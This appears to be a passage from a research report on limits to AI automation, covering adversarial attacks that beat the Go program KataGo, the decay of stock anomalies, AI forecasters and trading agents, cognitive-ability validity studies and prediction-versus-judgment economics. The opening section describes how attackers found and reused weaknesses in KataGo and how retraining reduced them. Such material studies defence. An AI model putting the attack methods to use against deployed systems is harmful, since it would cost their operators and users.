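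Most of the successful attacks were variations on the ring, but in December 2023 the attacker used an unrelated trick in which KataGo gave away two stones for no good reason.

The defences did make attacks harder. The attacker that won 81% of games against the program trained over nine rounds won only 4% when that program searched 4,096 positions per move. But the final attacker from the nine rounds still won 42% when the program searched 65,536.

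The variations on the ring look nearly the same to a person, and a novice can learn to defend against them from a short explanation. KataGo was trained on many examples and still failed when the ring was larger or the stones inside it had a different shape. It also cannot learn during a match, so it can lose in the same way game after game. A language model could at least read a warning or a record of its earlier defeats. The Go results are therefore better evidence about systems limited to trained skill than about the best AI of late 2026.

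### Stock-market patterns after publication

An attacker in Go has to induce a blunder, but a trading strategy can fail without anyone attacking it, because rivals who adopt the same strategy use up the profit.

Finance researchers call a pattern in share prices an anomaly if trading on it earns more than standard theory predicts. One example is momentum, the tendency of shares that have recently done well to keep doing well for a while. McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, examined 97 anomalies from 80 studies. For each anomaly, they calculated the return from buying the fifth of shares with the highest predicted returns and betting against the fifth with the lowest. They compared this return during the years the original study covered, between the end of its data and its publication, and after publication.

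| Period | Average monthly return |
|---|---|
| Years covered by the original study | 0.582% |
| Before publication | 0.402% |
| After publication | 0.264% |

After adjusting for differences between the predictors, they estimated that returns had fallen by 26% before publication and by 58% after it. Much of the first fall may be a correction for luck, because researchers who test many patterns will find some that worked by chance. Some traders probably also learned of the findings early, so luck accounts for at most 26 percentage points, which leaves at least 32 for the effect of publication.

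After publication, investors traded the affected shares more and bet more against those with the worst predicted returns. They would have had no reason to trade differently if the returns had been a fair reward for taking risks. Returns after publication also held up better where shares were risky or expensive to trade. This is what we would expect if professional investors read the research and competed for the profits. They took time to do so, since returns changed little in the first two years after publication and fell further in the third and fourth.

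Later studies differ on the size and cause of the decline. *Zeroing In on the Expected Returns of Anomalies* found a similar decline of about half, or 72% counting only observations after 2005 and 93% after trading costs. Jacobs and Müller (2018), in *Anomalies across the globe*, studied 241 anomalies in 39 stock markets and found a reliable decline after publication only in the United States. A 2024 study by Jonathan Brogaard and colleagues, summarized in LeCompte's *Why Stock Anomaly Returns Fade*, associates 61% of the decline with shares becoming easier to trade and gives publication a smaller role. The two causes overlap, because cheaper trading lets more competitors act on what they read. But if publication alone were enough, the decline should have appeared in more countries.

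Trading strategies that use AI models face this competition too. *Trading with the Devil* (2025) reports that risk-adjusted returns from strategies using large pretrained forecasting models fell steadily from early 2023 to early 2025. The releases of one such model, TimesFM, and its successor caused no sudden drop.

### How long a weakness stays open

A simple model gives the share of time for which an opponent can exploit a system. Suppose an opponent needs *A* days to find a weakness, and the operator then needs *R* days to notice and repair it. The search then starts again. Each cycle lasts *A* + *R* days, and the system is exposed for *R* of them, so the share of time exposed is

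R ÷ (A + R).

If attackers take 30 days to find a weakness and defenders take 10 days to repair it, the system is exposed 25% of the time. The table shows how that share changes when either side becomes faster.

| Days to find a weakness | Days to repair it | Share of time exposed |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10 | 25% |
| 30 | 5 | 14% |
| 30 | 1 | 3% |
| 3 | 1 | 25% |
| 3 | 10 | 77% |

The share of time the system is exposed depends only on the ratio of the two times. If AI makes attackers and defenders ten times faster, the system is still exposed for a quarter of the time, in many short periods instead of a few long ones. If only the attackers get faster, it is exposed for much more of the time. Adding opponents has a similar effect. When finding a weakness is largely a matter of luck, ten independent opponents will on average find the first one in about a tenth of the time one would need, which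 would also cut 30 days to three.

Go provides a rough estimate of the ratio. In the nine rounds of attack and defence, Tseng and colleagues used 18 times as much computation to find attacks as to train the defender against them. If both sides had equal computing power, a search would take 18 times as long as a repair, and the system would be exposed for 1/19 of the time, or about 5%. Real operators would probably do worse, because the researchers gave the defender each attack as soon as they found it, whereas a bank first has to notice that it is losing money.

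### Faster retraining and broader search

An employer may not mind that a system can't adapt during an encounter if retraining keeps it exposed for only 3% of the time. Payment fraud consists of many small encounters, so a bank that repairs a weakness within a day loses a day's worth of false payments. Human fraud teams may need weeks to recognize a new scheme and must then explain it to every branch, while a bank can update every copy of a model at once. The operator can also pay its own attackers to find weaknesses before release. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack takes few resources, and think that training on a large enough collection of attacks might protect a Go program completely. The operator would have to keep paying for retraining as long as opponents kept searching for weaknesses.

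Using more computing power for each decision is another possible substitute for adaptation. Wang and colleagues found that the ring attack beat the original KataGo 97% of the time when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, 82% at a million, and 72% at ten million. At the highest setting, one move takes more than an hour on an expensive home computer. Searching more positions could not fully make up for the network's errors in evaluating them. Search helped much more after the nine rounds of training, when eight times as much of it cut the new attacker's win rate from 81% to 4%.

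Neither remedy is enough when a high-stakes encounter ends before a repair is possible. A lawyer who hears surprising testimony in the morning may have to question the witness that afternoon. A company may negotiate the sale of its main business only once. In such cases, the share of time the system is exposed is a poor measure of risk, because an opponent who knows of a weakness can wait to exploit it until it is most valuable. Good preparation will prevent many surprises, but the system has to work out a response to the rest on the spot or leave them to a person.

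### AI forecasters and traders in 2026

AI now forecasts roughly as well as the best human forecasters. Metaculus, a forecasting website, compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on the same questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports the bots' average score against the professionals, where zero would be a tie.

| Season | Bots' score per question |
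|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The last two gaps are too small to show that the professionals were better, though four of them beat every individual bot in the summer. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that on 20 August a bot led the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines, and AI systems held five of the top ten places.

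Forecasting an election becomes adversarial when forecasters bet against each other. Unlike an opponent in Go, a candidate does not change their plans to defeat the forecaster. But a market price combines the views of everyone who has already bet, so a trader profits only by knowing something the price does not yet reflect.

ForecastBench, another contest, gives forecasters the market price for some of its questions. In July 2026 its organizers said that AI had probably matched superforecasters, people with outstanding records of prediction. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis, compared 527 entries with the market price. It found that 442 did significantly worse than the price and, after correction for the number of tests, none did significantly better. An AI system called Cassi and the median superforecaster came closest to beating it. Beating the market is therefore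 a higher standard than matching skilled people, and a machine that fails to do so may still be able to do a human forecaster's job.

AI traders have lost money in live markets. *Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu et al., 2026) gave six leading models $10,000 each to bet on real events. Over 57 days on the exchange Kalshi, the models lost between 16% and 31%. On a second exchange, Polymarket, they lost only about 1% on average over the last four weeks. They could search all of Polymarket for promising bets but were limited to a fixed list of markets on Kalshi, so part of the difference may come from being able to avoid bets where other traders knew more. These were the best models of January 2026, and much of the improvement in forecasting came later.

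Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, followed two larger groups of agents that used Alibaba's Qwen models to trade cryptocurrency. In the first group, 3,505 agents traded real money for three weeks, and 16% made a profit after fees of 2.3% per trade. On one day, 1,544 of the agents bought the same token within an hour. Agents built on one model and given similar instructions can evidently act alike, and a rival who foresees such a rush could buy first and sell to them.

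In the second group, 41% of completed trades made money over four days in August, compared with 50% for a sample of ordinary traders on the same exchange. The sample came from a leaderboard, so it may have included unusually good traders. Opponents also do not seem to explain the agents' losses, because most of the accounts used pretend money and gave other traders no positions to react to. The typical agent borrowed to multiply its stake by five in both calm and volatile markets, which is a familiar risk-management mistake. When Barton and colleagues replayed 416 of the situations with leading models from several companies, they could not detect a difference in the quality of the decisions.

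Work against opponents requires a different kind of forecasting, because a negotiator or general needs to predict how the other side would respond to a particular move. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that about a year earlier, AI did much worse on conditional questions like these than on ordinary ones. Experts at the Forecasting Research Institute told him they thought AI was still worse at conditional questions than the best people, and they expected it to improve gradually.

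### How much work has an opponent

Employment statistics do not classify jobs by whether they involve opponents, so any estimate of how many do is rough. In round numbers, the United States has 1.3 million active-duty military personnel, 1.2 million security guards, 800,000 police officers and detectives, 800,000 lawyers, 500,000 people who sell or trade securities, and 200,000 information security analysts. That is 4.8 million people, or about 3% of the workforce. Adding sales representatives, purchasing agents, debt collectors, insurance investigators and marketing staff might double the share to 6%.

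Many of these people's hours involve no opponent. Lawyers draft wills, and guards spend most nights without an incident. If opponents matter in half the hours, the adversarial work in these occupations makes up 1.5% to 3% of all work. Other jobs have smaller adversarial parts, such as a bookkeeper's check for false invoices or a recruiter's check for invented qualifications. If these take up 2% of everyone else's time, the total is about 3.5% to 5%. Even twice that would leave at least 90% of work without an opponent, so this kind of novelty alone could not stop machines from doing most jobs.

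Much of the adversarial work is also zero-sum, so one side gains what the other loses. If both companies in a contract dispute double their spending on lawyers, their chances of winning stay about the same and neither produces more goods. A trader who buys a share a second before a rival gains at the rival's expense. If people kept such jobs while machines took over factories, offices and shops, total output might be barely lower than under full automation.

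Protective work is different because production depends on it. A factory stops if an attacker disables its computers, and customers abandon a payment system they can't trust. People already do this work, so failing to automate it would not by itself reduce output. But AI could speed up attackers while human defenders work at the same speed. In the model, if attackers find a weakness in three days instead of 30 and repairs still take ten, exposure rises from 25% to 77%. Defenders would then need faster tools just to keep the rest of the economy running as it does now.

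## What mental ability tests say about the demands of jobs

If jobs depend heavily on solving unfamiliar problems, people who are good at solving such problems should do those jobs better. Industrial psychologists have collected evidence on this for about a century, because employers want to know whom to hire. Most of it concerns general mental ability, which is what different cognitive tests have in common.

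The most influential studies used the General Aptitude Test Battery, which the US Employment Service tried out in hundreds of occupations between 1950 and 1985. Its general score combines tests of vocabulary, arithmetic reasoning and three-dimensional space. Vocabulary is a crystallized ability, while picturing how an unfamiliar shape folds is closer to a fluid one. Because the score mixes the two, it can show how much ability matters in a job but not which kind.

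### How psychologists estimate validity

A test's validity is the correlation between people's scores and their later job performance, usually as rated by a supervisor. A validity of 0 means the scores don't help predict performance, and 1 means they predict it perfectly.

The raw correlation in a study is usually too low, partly because supervisors are imperfect judges. If two supervisors rate the same employees and their ratings correlate at 0.60, the ratings have a reliability of 0.60. To correct for this measurement error, psychologists divide the raw correlation by the square root of the reliability.

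Range restriction lowers the correlation further. A study usually covers only people who got the job. If the employer turned away low scorers, the remaining workers differ less in ability than the applicants did, and ability seems to matter less than it does. The standard correction is

corrected validity = U × r ÷ √(1 + (U<sup>2</sup> − 1) × r<sup>2</sup>),

where r is the validity before this correction and U is the standard deviation of scores among applicants divided by the standard deviation among employees.

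Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, retrace the best-known estimate, which the psychologist John Hunter made for jobs of medium complexity. The raw correlation averaged 0.28. Hunter assumed a reliability of 0.60, which raised it to 0.28 ÷ √0.60 = 0.36. He then estimated that scores varied 1.5 times as much among applicants as among employees. The formula gives

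1.5 × 0.36 ÷ √(1 + 1.25 × 0.36<sup>2</sup>) = 0.50,

and Hunter's own figure was 0.51. Nearly two-thirds of the increase comes from the correction for range restriction.

### Complex jobs and simple ones

In 1984 John and Ronda Hunter reported that mental ability predicts performance better in more complex jobs. Complexity here depends mainly on what workers do with information. Coordinating or synthesizing it counts as high, analysing or computing as medium, and copying or comparing as low. *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology* (Schmidt and Hunter, 1998) gave figures for five levels of complexity, based on more than 32,000 employees in 515 jobs.

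| Type of job | Validity of general mental ability |
|---|---|
| Professional and managerial | 0.58 |
| Complex technical | 0.56 |
| Medium complexity (62% of US jobs) | 0.51 |
| Semi-skilled | 0.40 |
| Unskilled | 0.23 |

Workers also differ more in output when the work is complex. Schmidt and Hunter estimate the standard deviation of output at 48% of the average in managerial and professional jobs and 19% in unskilled and semi-skilled ones. Given the validities in the table, a manager or professional one standard deviation above average in ability would produce about 28% more than average for the job (0.58 × 48%), while an unskilled worker with the same advantage would produce only about 4% more.

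We would expect this gradient if complex jobs contained more unfamiliar problems. But it could also exist if such problems were rare in every job, because complex jobs require more knowledge and able people acquire knowledge faster.

### The downward revision

Sackett and colleagues accept Hunter's correction for imperfect ratings but reject his correction for range restriction. The employers in these studies never saw the test scores, and in 80% of the studies the participants already had the job when they took the test. Hiring could have narrowed the range of scores only if employers had chosen people on some other basis related to the test, such as an interview.

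Indirect selection of this kind has little effect on the spread of test scores. If an employer hires the top half of applicants by test score, the standard deviation of scores falls to 60% of its original value. If the employer instead hires the top 30% on an interview that correlates with the test at 0.5, the standard deviation falls only to about 90%. Sackett and colleagues found no correlations between selection methods much above 0.5, while Hunter's estimate would require a correlation of at least 0.8. In a later set of 264 studies using the same test, the standard deviation among employees was 94% of the estimate for applicants.

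Without the correction for range restriction, and with American and European studies combined, they estimate the validity of general mental ability at 0.31 instead of 0.51. Dropping the correction accounts for 0.15 of the difference. Including jobs at every level of complexity, where Hunter's figure covered only the medium level, accounts for 0.04, and adding other data sets accounts for 0.01. For studies from this century, *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023) gives a lower corrected figure of 0.22, based on 153 samples and 40,740 people.

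Defenders of the older figure think range restriction is common even when employers don't use tests. Kulikowski (2023), in *It takes more than meta-analysis to kill cognitive ability*, argues that people drift into jobs that suit their ability, and that employers select for it through interviews and educational requirements. Oh, Le and Roth (2023), in *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation*, also challenge the advice against correcting studies of existing employees. *Response to speculations about concurrent validities in selection* adds that the range can narrow at both ends, for example if an employer dismisses the weakest workers and promotes the strongest.

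In *A reply to commentaries on "Revisiting the design of selection systems"*, Sackett, Berry and colleagues agree that researchers should correct for range restriction when they know how much scores varied among applicants, but say that researchers seldom have that information. When they applied Hunter's method to the newer studies, with an adjustment for differences between applicant pools, scores varied only 6% more among applicants than among employees. For the older studies, they derived an intermediate estimate from Salgado and Moscoso's *Meta-Analysis of the Validity of General Mental Ability for Five Performance Criteria* (2019), which drew on 467 of the original technical reports. By that estimate, the standard deviation of scores among employees was 86% of that among applicants. Correcting for this would raise a validity of 0.31 to about 0.35, still far below 0.51.

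A stronger objection is that supervisors' ratings miss much of what workers can do. Cucina and Hayes, in *Rumors of general mental ability's demise are the next red herring*, reanalysed studies that had measured performance with both supervisors' ratings and hands-on tests of the job's tasks. Corrected only for measurement error, ability correlated 0.27 with the ratings and 0.49 with the hands-on tests. Sackett and colleagues accept that their conclusions apply only to ratings of overall performance. The hands-on tests may be the better guide for automation, because a supervisor's rating can also reflect how well a person gets on with colleagues.

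The complexity gradient has so far held up in later estimates, though the validities are lower. Salgado and Moscoso estimated validities of 0.50, 0.44 and 0.32 for jobs of high, medium and low complexity, compared with 0.56, 0.50 and 0.39 in the Hunters' analysis. Applying the same correction for range restriction at every level cannot create a gradient, because it raises all the validities by similar proportions. But Salgado and Moscoso found more range restriction in highly complex jobs, so part of their gradient may depend on this disputed correction. Errors in performance ratings have the opposite effect, making the gradient look smaller, because ratings are less reliable for complex jobs. Sackett and colleagues cite average reliabilities of 0.48 for complex jobs and 0.60 for simple ones, and correcting with 0.48 instead of 0.60 would raise the validity for complex jobs by 12%.

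### What a validity of 0.31 means

Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variance in one quantity that the other statistically accounts for, so at a validity of 0.31, general mental ability accounts for 0.31<sup>2</sup>, or about 10%, of the variance in job performance. The table compares this with the other two estimates. Its last column shows the share of people in the top half for ability who would also be in the top half for performance if both followed a bell curve. With no correlation, that share would be 50%.

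| Validity | Variance accounted for | In the top half for both |
|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 26% | 67% |
| 0.31 | 10% | 60% |
| 0.22 | 5% | 57% |

At a validity of 0.31, someone one standard deviation above average in ability would be expected to perform at about the 62nd percentile. An employer hiring thousands of people can still gain a lot from such a test, but it predicts any one person's performance poorly. Effort, experience, health and good management account for some of the 90% of variation in performance that the test doesn't predict.

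### Tests of fluid and crystallized ability

Across more than 400 studies from the past century, tests of crystallized ability predicted grades and performance in training and on the job better than tests of fluid ability. The same was true when the comparison covered only jobs of medium complexity. This suggests that unfamiliar problems are not the main difficulty in most jobs, because if they were, tests of fluid ability should be the best predictors of performance.

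Cucina and Hayes report similar results for reasoning tests. Nonverbal tests, which typically use shapes and patterns, come closest to measuring fluid ability. The validities below are corrected for measurement error but not for range restriction.

| Reasoning test | Training | Simulated work tasks | Supervisors' ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonverbal | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.14 |
| Verbal | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.19 |
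| Quantitative | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.26 |

The nonverbal tests did worst even at predicting success in training, where much of the material is new to the trainee. This is probably because people learn new material by relating it to what they already know, so a trainee who reads well and is comfortable with numbers has an advantage. However, all three tests require reasoning, so the verbal and quantitative ones are not pure measures of crystallized ability.

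*Human Cognitive Abilities* (2019), a University of Minnesota dissertation, found no major difference in validity between fluid and crystallized ability. It also reports that inconsistent classification of tests is widespread in the field, which could explain some of the disagreement. If one researcher classifies arithmetic problems as tests of fluid ability and another as tests of crystallized ability, they will reach different results from the same studies.

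Neither result suggests that fluid ability predicts performance better than crystallized ability. But a test of crystallized ability also measures fluid ability indirectly. People build a large vocabulary over decades, and those with more fluid ability learn more in that time. A vocabulary test may therefore predict performance partly because it reflects the fluid ability that helped the person learn the words.

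### How ability works through job knowledge

Schmidt and Hunter conclude that ability improves performance mainly because able people learn more about their jobs, and learn it faster. They base this on path models, which estimate how much of one variable's effect passes through another. Cucina and Hayes calculate an average correlation of 0.50 between ability and job knowledge. If each standard deviation of knowledge raises performance by half a standard deviation, ability's indirect effect through knowledge is 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.25. A direct effect of 0.05 would bring the total effect to 0.30.

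The invented numbers in this example match the proportions that Schmidt and Hunter report for non-supervisory jobs, where the direct effect is about 20% as large as the indirect one. About five-sixths of the total effect therefore comes through job knowledge. In supervisory jobs, the direct effect is about 50% as large, so about two-thirds comes through knowledge. This may be because supervisors more often face situations that their knowledge does not cover, such as a quarrel between two good employees, but this cannot be confirmed from the models.

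Salgado and Moscoso's results for different measures of performance also fit this account. In jobs of medium complexity, the validity of ability tests was 0.64 for grades in training, 0.55 for tests on samples of the work, 0.44 for supervisors' ratings and 0.37 for production records. The tests were thus much better at predicting how well people learned a job than how much they produced once they were doing it.

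If ability helped only with learning, though, high scorers' advantage should shrink as slower learners caught up. Schmidt and Hunter found that performance in mid-level jobs rises steadily for about five years and then levels off, yet they report that ability keeps predicting performance indefinitely. Likewise, among 10,088 people in 31 US military occupations, high scorers' advantage hardly changed with experience.

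One explanation is that slower learners never catch up because jobs keep changing. Another is that experienced workers use their ability directly every day, and the path models underestimate this because tests of job knowledge also measure some reasoning. Either explanation would make ability more important than the five-sixths figure suggests. An automated system would need regular retraining or an ability to learn if the first is right, and would need to reason well about cases it could not settle from knowledge alone if the second is right.

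### Older workers

Fluid ability declines with age while crystallized ability holds up much better, so older workers show how a drop in fluid ability affects performance. In 1984 the psychologist Timothy Salthouse published a study of typists aged 19 to 72. The older typists reacted to a signal and tapped their fingers more slowly than the younger ones, but typed just as fast. Salthouse varied how many upcoming letters the typists could see and found that the older ones looked further ahead, which gave them more time to prepare each keystroke.

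Typing is highly repetitive, but the result holds for work in general. Schmidt and Hunter put the correlation between age and job performance at −0.01. In 2008, Thomas Ng and Daniel Feldman combined 380 studies and also found that age was largely unrelated to how well people did the core tasks of their jobs.

Suppose a worker's fluid ability falls by one standard deviation between the ages of 30 and 60. If that decline affected performance as much as a one-standard-deviation difference in general mental ability between two workers does, a validity of 0.31 would imply a fall from the 50th percentile of performance to the 38th. Average performance does not fall nearly this much. Experience can explain only part of this stability, because it improves performance little after the first five years.

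Air traffic control is a harder test, because controllers have to make quick decisions as traffic changes. In 2009 Ashley Nunes and Arthur Kramer compared younger and older controllers with people of the same ages who did other work. Experience gave the older controllers only limited protection against the usual decline on basic mental tests, but much more protection on simulated air traffic tasks, especially complex ones.

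These studies probably understate how much ageing harms performance. People whose performance drops may retire, move to easier work or lose their jobs, and so drop out of the data. A 60-year-old controller may also have less fluid ability than at 30 but still have plenty, so the results show that experienced workers can keep doing their jobs after losing some fluid ability, not that they could do them without any.

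### From workers to machines

If people need ability mainly to acquire job knowledge, and a developer can supply that knowledge in training, an AI model may be able to do the job with little ability of its own. Path models and studies of ageing support this argument, as does the weak correlation between fluid intelligence tests and job performance.

It works only for knowledge that a developer can supply. Much of what employees learn about their own firm is missing from training data, so a model would have to learn it on the job. The path models suggest that ability helps people most with this kind of learning. They therefore support the case for trained skill in standardized work and for an efficient learner in work that depends on local knowledge.

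Validity studies also compare only employed people, all of whom have more than minimal fluid ability. Suppose a job requires a score of at least 70 on a fluid test, scoring higher does not improve performance, and everyone in the job scores above 80. The correlation between scores and performance among these workers will be zero, even though someone who scored 50 could not do the job. For the same reason, eyesight would explain very little of the variation in how well hospital cleaners perform, but a robot that could not see would be useless.

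Brain injuries give some indication of how lower fluid ability affects people's work. In 1985 Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio described an accountant, known as EVR, who had lost parts of both frontal lobes in tumour surgery. His IQ was still well above average and he kept his professional knowledge, but he was so disorganized that he lost one job after another. Conventional IQ tests rely partly on crystallized ability and can miss such damage, as Hebb and Penfield had suspected. In 1995 John Duncan and colleagues tested three other patients with frontal injuries and high IQs, who scored more than 20 points lower on a test of fluid ability than on a conventional IQ test.

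EVR's case suggests that knowledge alone may not be enough to keep even an accounting job. However, frontal injuries also impair planning and motivation, so reduced fluid ability may not be why he lost his jobs. A model that works within a harness gets some of its organization from that software, which can remind it of deadlines and give it one task at a time.

Finally, expert knowledge, like skill at chess, is a sign of learning ability in people but not in machines. Validity studies therefore include hardly any tax advisers who have expert knowledge but almost no ability to learn, whereas a developer could build such a system by training it on enough tax cases. An employer can usually count on an adviser who passed a tax exam to cope when the law changes, but would have to test that separately in a machine that passed the same exam.

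## Prediction and judgment as separate inputs to a decision

A tax adviser can tell a client how likely an audit is if the client claims a doubtful deduction. The client still has to decide how bad an audit would be. In *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019) build an economic theory of AI on this difference. They divide a decision into prediction, which estimates how likely each outcome is, and judgment, which determines how good or bad each outcome would be. They argue that AI greatly lowers the monetary cost of prediction and leaves judgment to people. If so, lack of judgment could limit automation even where a model's training covers the work well.

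In their notation, a decision-maker chooses an action *x* without knowing the state of the world, θ. A signal *s* changes the probabilities of the possible states. The best action is the one with the highest value of

Σ P(θ | s) × u(x, θ),

summed over the states. Prediction supplies the probabilities, P(θ | s), and judgment supplies the payoffs, u(x, θ). Textbook decision theory treats the payoffs as known. Agrawal and colleagues assume that a person has to spend time working them out.

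### A payment that may be fraudulent

The main example is a bank deciding whether to approve a card payment. Suppose approving a genuine payment earns the bank $10, approving a fraudulent one loses $500, and refusing a fraudulent one costs nothing. The bank doesn't know what it loses by refusing a genuine payment. The loss could be zero if customers pay another way, or $60 on average if some close their accounts.

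Out of 10,000 payments, 100 are fraudulent. If the bank can't tell which, it has to treat them all alike. Approving them all earns

9,900 × $10 − 100 × $500 = $49,000,

while refusing them all earns nothing at best. The bank approves everything, and knowing the cost of a wrongful refusal would not change its decision.

Suppose a model flags 1,000 of the payments, 80 of them fraudulent. The bank still approves the other 9,000, because only 20 of them are fraudulent. How it should handle the flagged payments depends on the unknown cost.

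| Cost of refusing a genuine payment | Approve all flagged payments | Refuse all flagged payments |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | −$30,800 | $0 |
| $60 | −$30,800 | −$55,200 |

If the bank considers both costs equally likely, it should refuse the flagged payments, for an expected loss of $27,600. If it knew which cost was correct, it would refuse them in one case and approve them in the other, with an average loss of $15,400. Judgment, which was worth nothing before the bank had the model, is therefore now worth $12,200.

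Further improvements in prediction can make this judgment less valuable again. A model that classified every payment correctly would never lead the bank to refuse a genuine one, so the bank would not need to know what such a refusal costs.

Agrawal and colleagues instead explain the link between prediction and judgment by the time that judgment takes. With a prediction, people know which situation to think about, so they waste less time on situations that won't arise. Prediction and judgment are therefore usually complements, meaning each makes the other more valuable. The exception is when judgment is so easy that people without a prediction would think through several situations. Better judgment then helps them more than it helps people with a prediction, who have only one situation to consider.

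The effect of better prediction on the value of judgment also depends on what the judgment reveals, as Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb showed in *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2018). A company that cannot forecast demand will usually stay out of a risky new market, so judgment changes its decision only by revealing a hidden benefit. With a good forecast, the company enters whenever demand looks strong, and judgment then changes its decision only by revealing a hidden cost. Easy access to good forecasts therefore favours people who notice what could go wrong with an attractive plan.

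### Learning judgment from recorded choices

A model can learn to act on a payoff that nobody has told it. In the bank example, approving a payment is the better choice when

p < (10 + c) ÷ (510 + c),

where p is the chance of fraud and c is the cost in dollars of refusing a genuine payment. The limit is about 2% if c is zero and 12% if c is $60. If experienced reviewers approve payments up to a 12% risk of fraud and refuse riskier ones, their choices imply a cost of about $60. A model trained on thousands of those choices would learn to draw the line in the same place.

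Agrawal and colleagues expected machines to learn from being overridden. When a person overrides a machine because of a drawback it didn't account for, the override becomes training data, and after enough overrides the machine can predict the next one. Driving is an example. According to Digitopoly's *The Simple Economics of Machine Intelligence* (2016), innovators stopped trying to write a rule for every situation. Instead, they recorded millions of miles of human driving and trained AI to predict what a human driver would do. This approach can extend to passengers' comfort, which human drivers consider but sensors can't easily observe. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb mention in *Prediction Machines* (2018) that Waymo's self-driving cars had to learn to brake smoothly.

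A model that learns this way also copies people's mistakes. If the reviewers overestimate how many customers leave after a refusal, the model will approve too many frauds. The bank could measure this loss by counting the refused customers who close their accounts within a year, but that would turn the judgment into a prediction. Much of what the framework calls judgment seems to be prediction about effects further in the future. The rest is how much the bank cares about those effects, such as how much profit it would give up to avoid embarrassing honest customers.

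### When past choices are not enough

Some decisions are too rare to learn from in this way. A company may sell its main business only once, and may not know for ten years whether that was wise. Agrawal and colleagues give the example of American presidential elections, which happen only every four years. They add that privacy can keep data from the machine, and that workers may sabotage the training of their replacement.

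In their 2019 paper, they speculated that machines would handle the most common situations, where somebody already knows the best action, and the rarest, where nobody does and a machine can follow a safe default as well as a person can. People would handle the situations in between. However, the AI assistant in the customer-support study was most useful for moderately rare problems, because the company had pooled its agents' records. Pooling may therefore let machines handle many of these in-between situations too.

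Judgment is harder to automate in new situations. Suppose a government presses a bank to stop payments to a lawful charity that supports protesters. A model might accurately predict how regulators, customers and staff would react to each choice. But the bank has never had to decide how much its independence is worth, so the model can't find the answer in the bank's records. The model may have read about other companies under similar pressure, but those companies made different choices. It would have to apply the bank's general principles to a case nobody at the bank had considered, which takes fluid intelligence, and the principles may not determine the answer.

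Sometimes an organization has not worked out its own aims. Prat (2019), in *Comment on "Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity"*, describes universities that use AI to choose applicants. Past records can show who is likely to get good grades. But a university also wants graduates who will behave ethically and add to its reputation and finances, and nobody knows exactly how grades relate to those aims. Prat concludes that university leaders need to ask deeper questions about their goals, which AI can't answer. Current models could help study what becomes of graduates, but the university would still have to choose between, for example, richer graduates and more public-spirited ones.

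### Goals, trade-offs and research taste

The word "judgment" can refer to setting goals, weighing outcomes or research taste. A university sets a goal when it decides to value public service. It weighs outcomes when it decides how much lower grades it would accept in exchange. Research taste is skill at choosing promising problems and experiments and interpreting the results. A scientist can have excellent research taste without having any say in the laboratory's goals.

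In 2025, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb drew a related distinction in *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind*. "Payoff judgment" means knowing which action to take in a given situation. "Opportunity judgment", which is closer to research taste, means recognizing a chance to start or improve something. Suppose a worker finds each further improvement with probability γ and stops after failing to find one. If each improvement is worth M, the expected value of the work is

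γM ÷ (1 − γ).

A worker with γ = 0.8 produces 4M on average, and one with γ = 0.9 produces 9M. If a tool doubles the value of each improvement, they produce 8M and 18M, so the gap between them grows from 5M to 10M. This is consistent with the 2018 result about hidden benefits, which concerned an option already under consideration. But the gap grows only if the tool doesn't find improvements itself, and according to the paper, generative AI supplies some of both kinds of judgment.

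The same economists applied their view to very capable AI in *Machine Intelligence and Human Judgment* (2025), published in the IMF's magazine. They imagine an island of millions of cheap, tireless geniuses who can do anything that can be done on a computer. They argue that as AI gets better at prediction, the distribution of judgment will increasingly determine who has wealth and power. Their *Genius on Demand* considers which questions such capable AI should handle.

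The three economists supported this with two studies. In customer support, AI helped novices most because it could predict the best reply, which had been the experts' advantage. A study of scientists by Aidan Toner-Rodgers reported that the output of the top tenth rose by 81%, supposedly because they were better at choosing among the AI's suggestions. MIT, where Toner-Rodgers had been a student, said in May 2025 that it had no confidence in the study's data. The remaining study, on customer support, shows AI replacing prediction but provides little evidence on whether judgment becomes more valuable. The economists also acknowledged that more sophisticated AI may change which forms of judgment remain scarce.

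### AI's skill at designing experiments

AI can now design some experiments better than experts can. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave eight AI research problems to 20 models and 24 human experts, with at least two experts per problem. Each model or expert decided which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, while the same AI programmer did all the coding. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one advanced AI chip.

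Jaffe and Sherburn compared each model with the best human attempt at each problem. A model that needed 20 hours of computing to reach a score that the human reached in 40 was twice as efficient. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient on average (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about one-thirtieth of the cost. The efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, but the quality of their final results has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration.

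Every problem came with a clear score that took only minutes to calculate. In the economists' terms, Jaffe and Sherburn had supplied the payoffs, so they mainly tested whether models could predict which experiment would raise the score and learn from the result. They did not test whether models can choose problems worth solving.

They also ran four of the problems with the scoring rule hidden. Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency relative to the experts fell from 1.12 to 0.54, which fits Epoch AI's finding that models do worse on open-ended tasks. The drop was not statistically significant, and the comparison is unfair to the model because the experts had worked with the scoring rule. Opus 5.0 often guessed what the hidden test measured and built a similar one from public data. Employees do much the same on a larger scale when a manager hasn't explained what they want.

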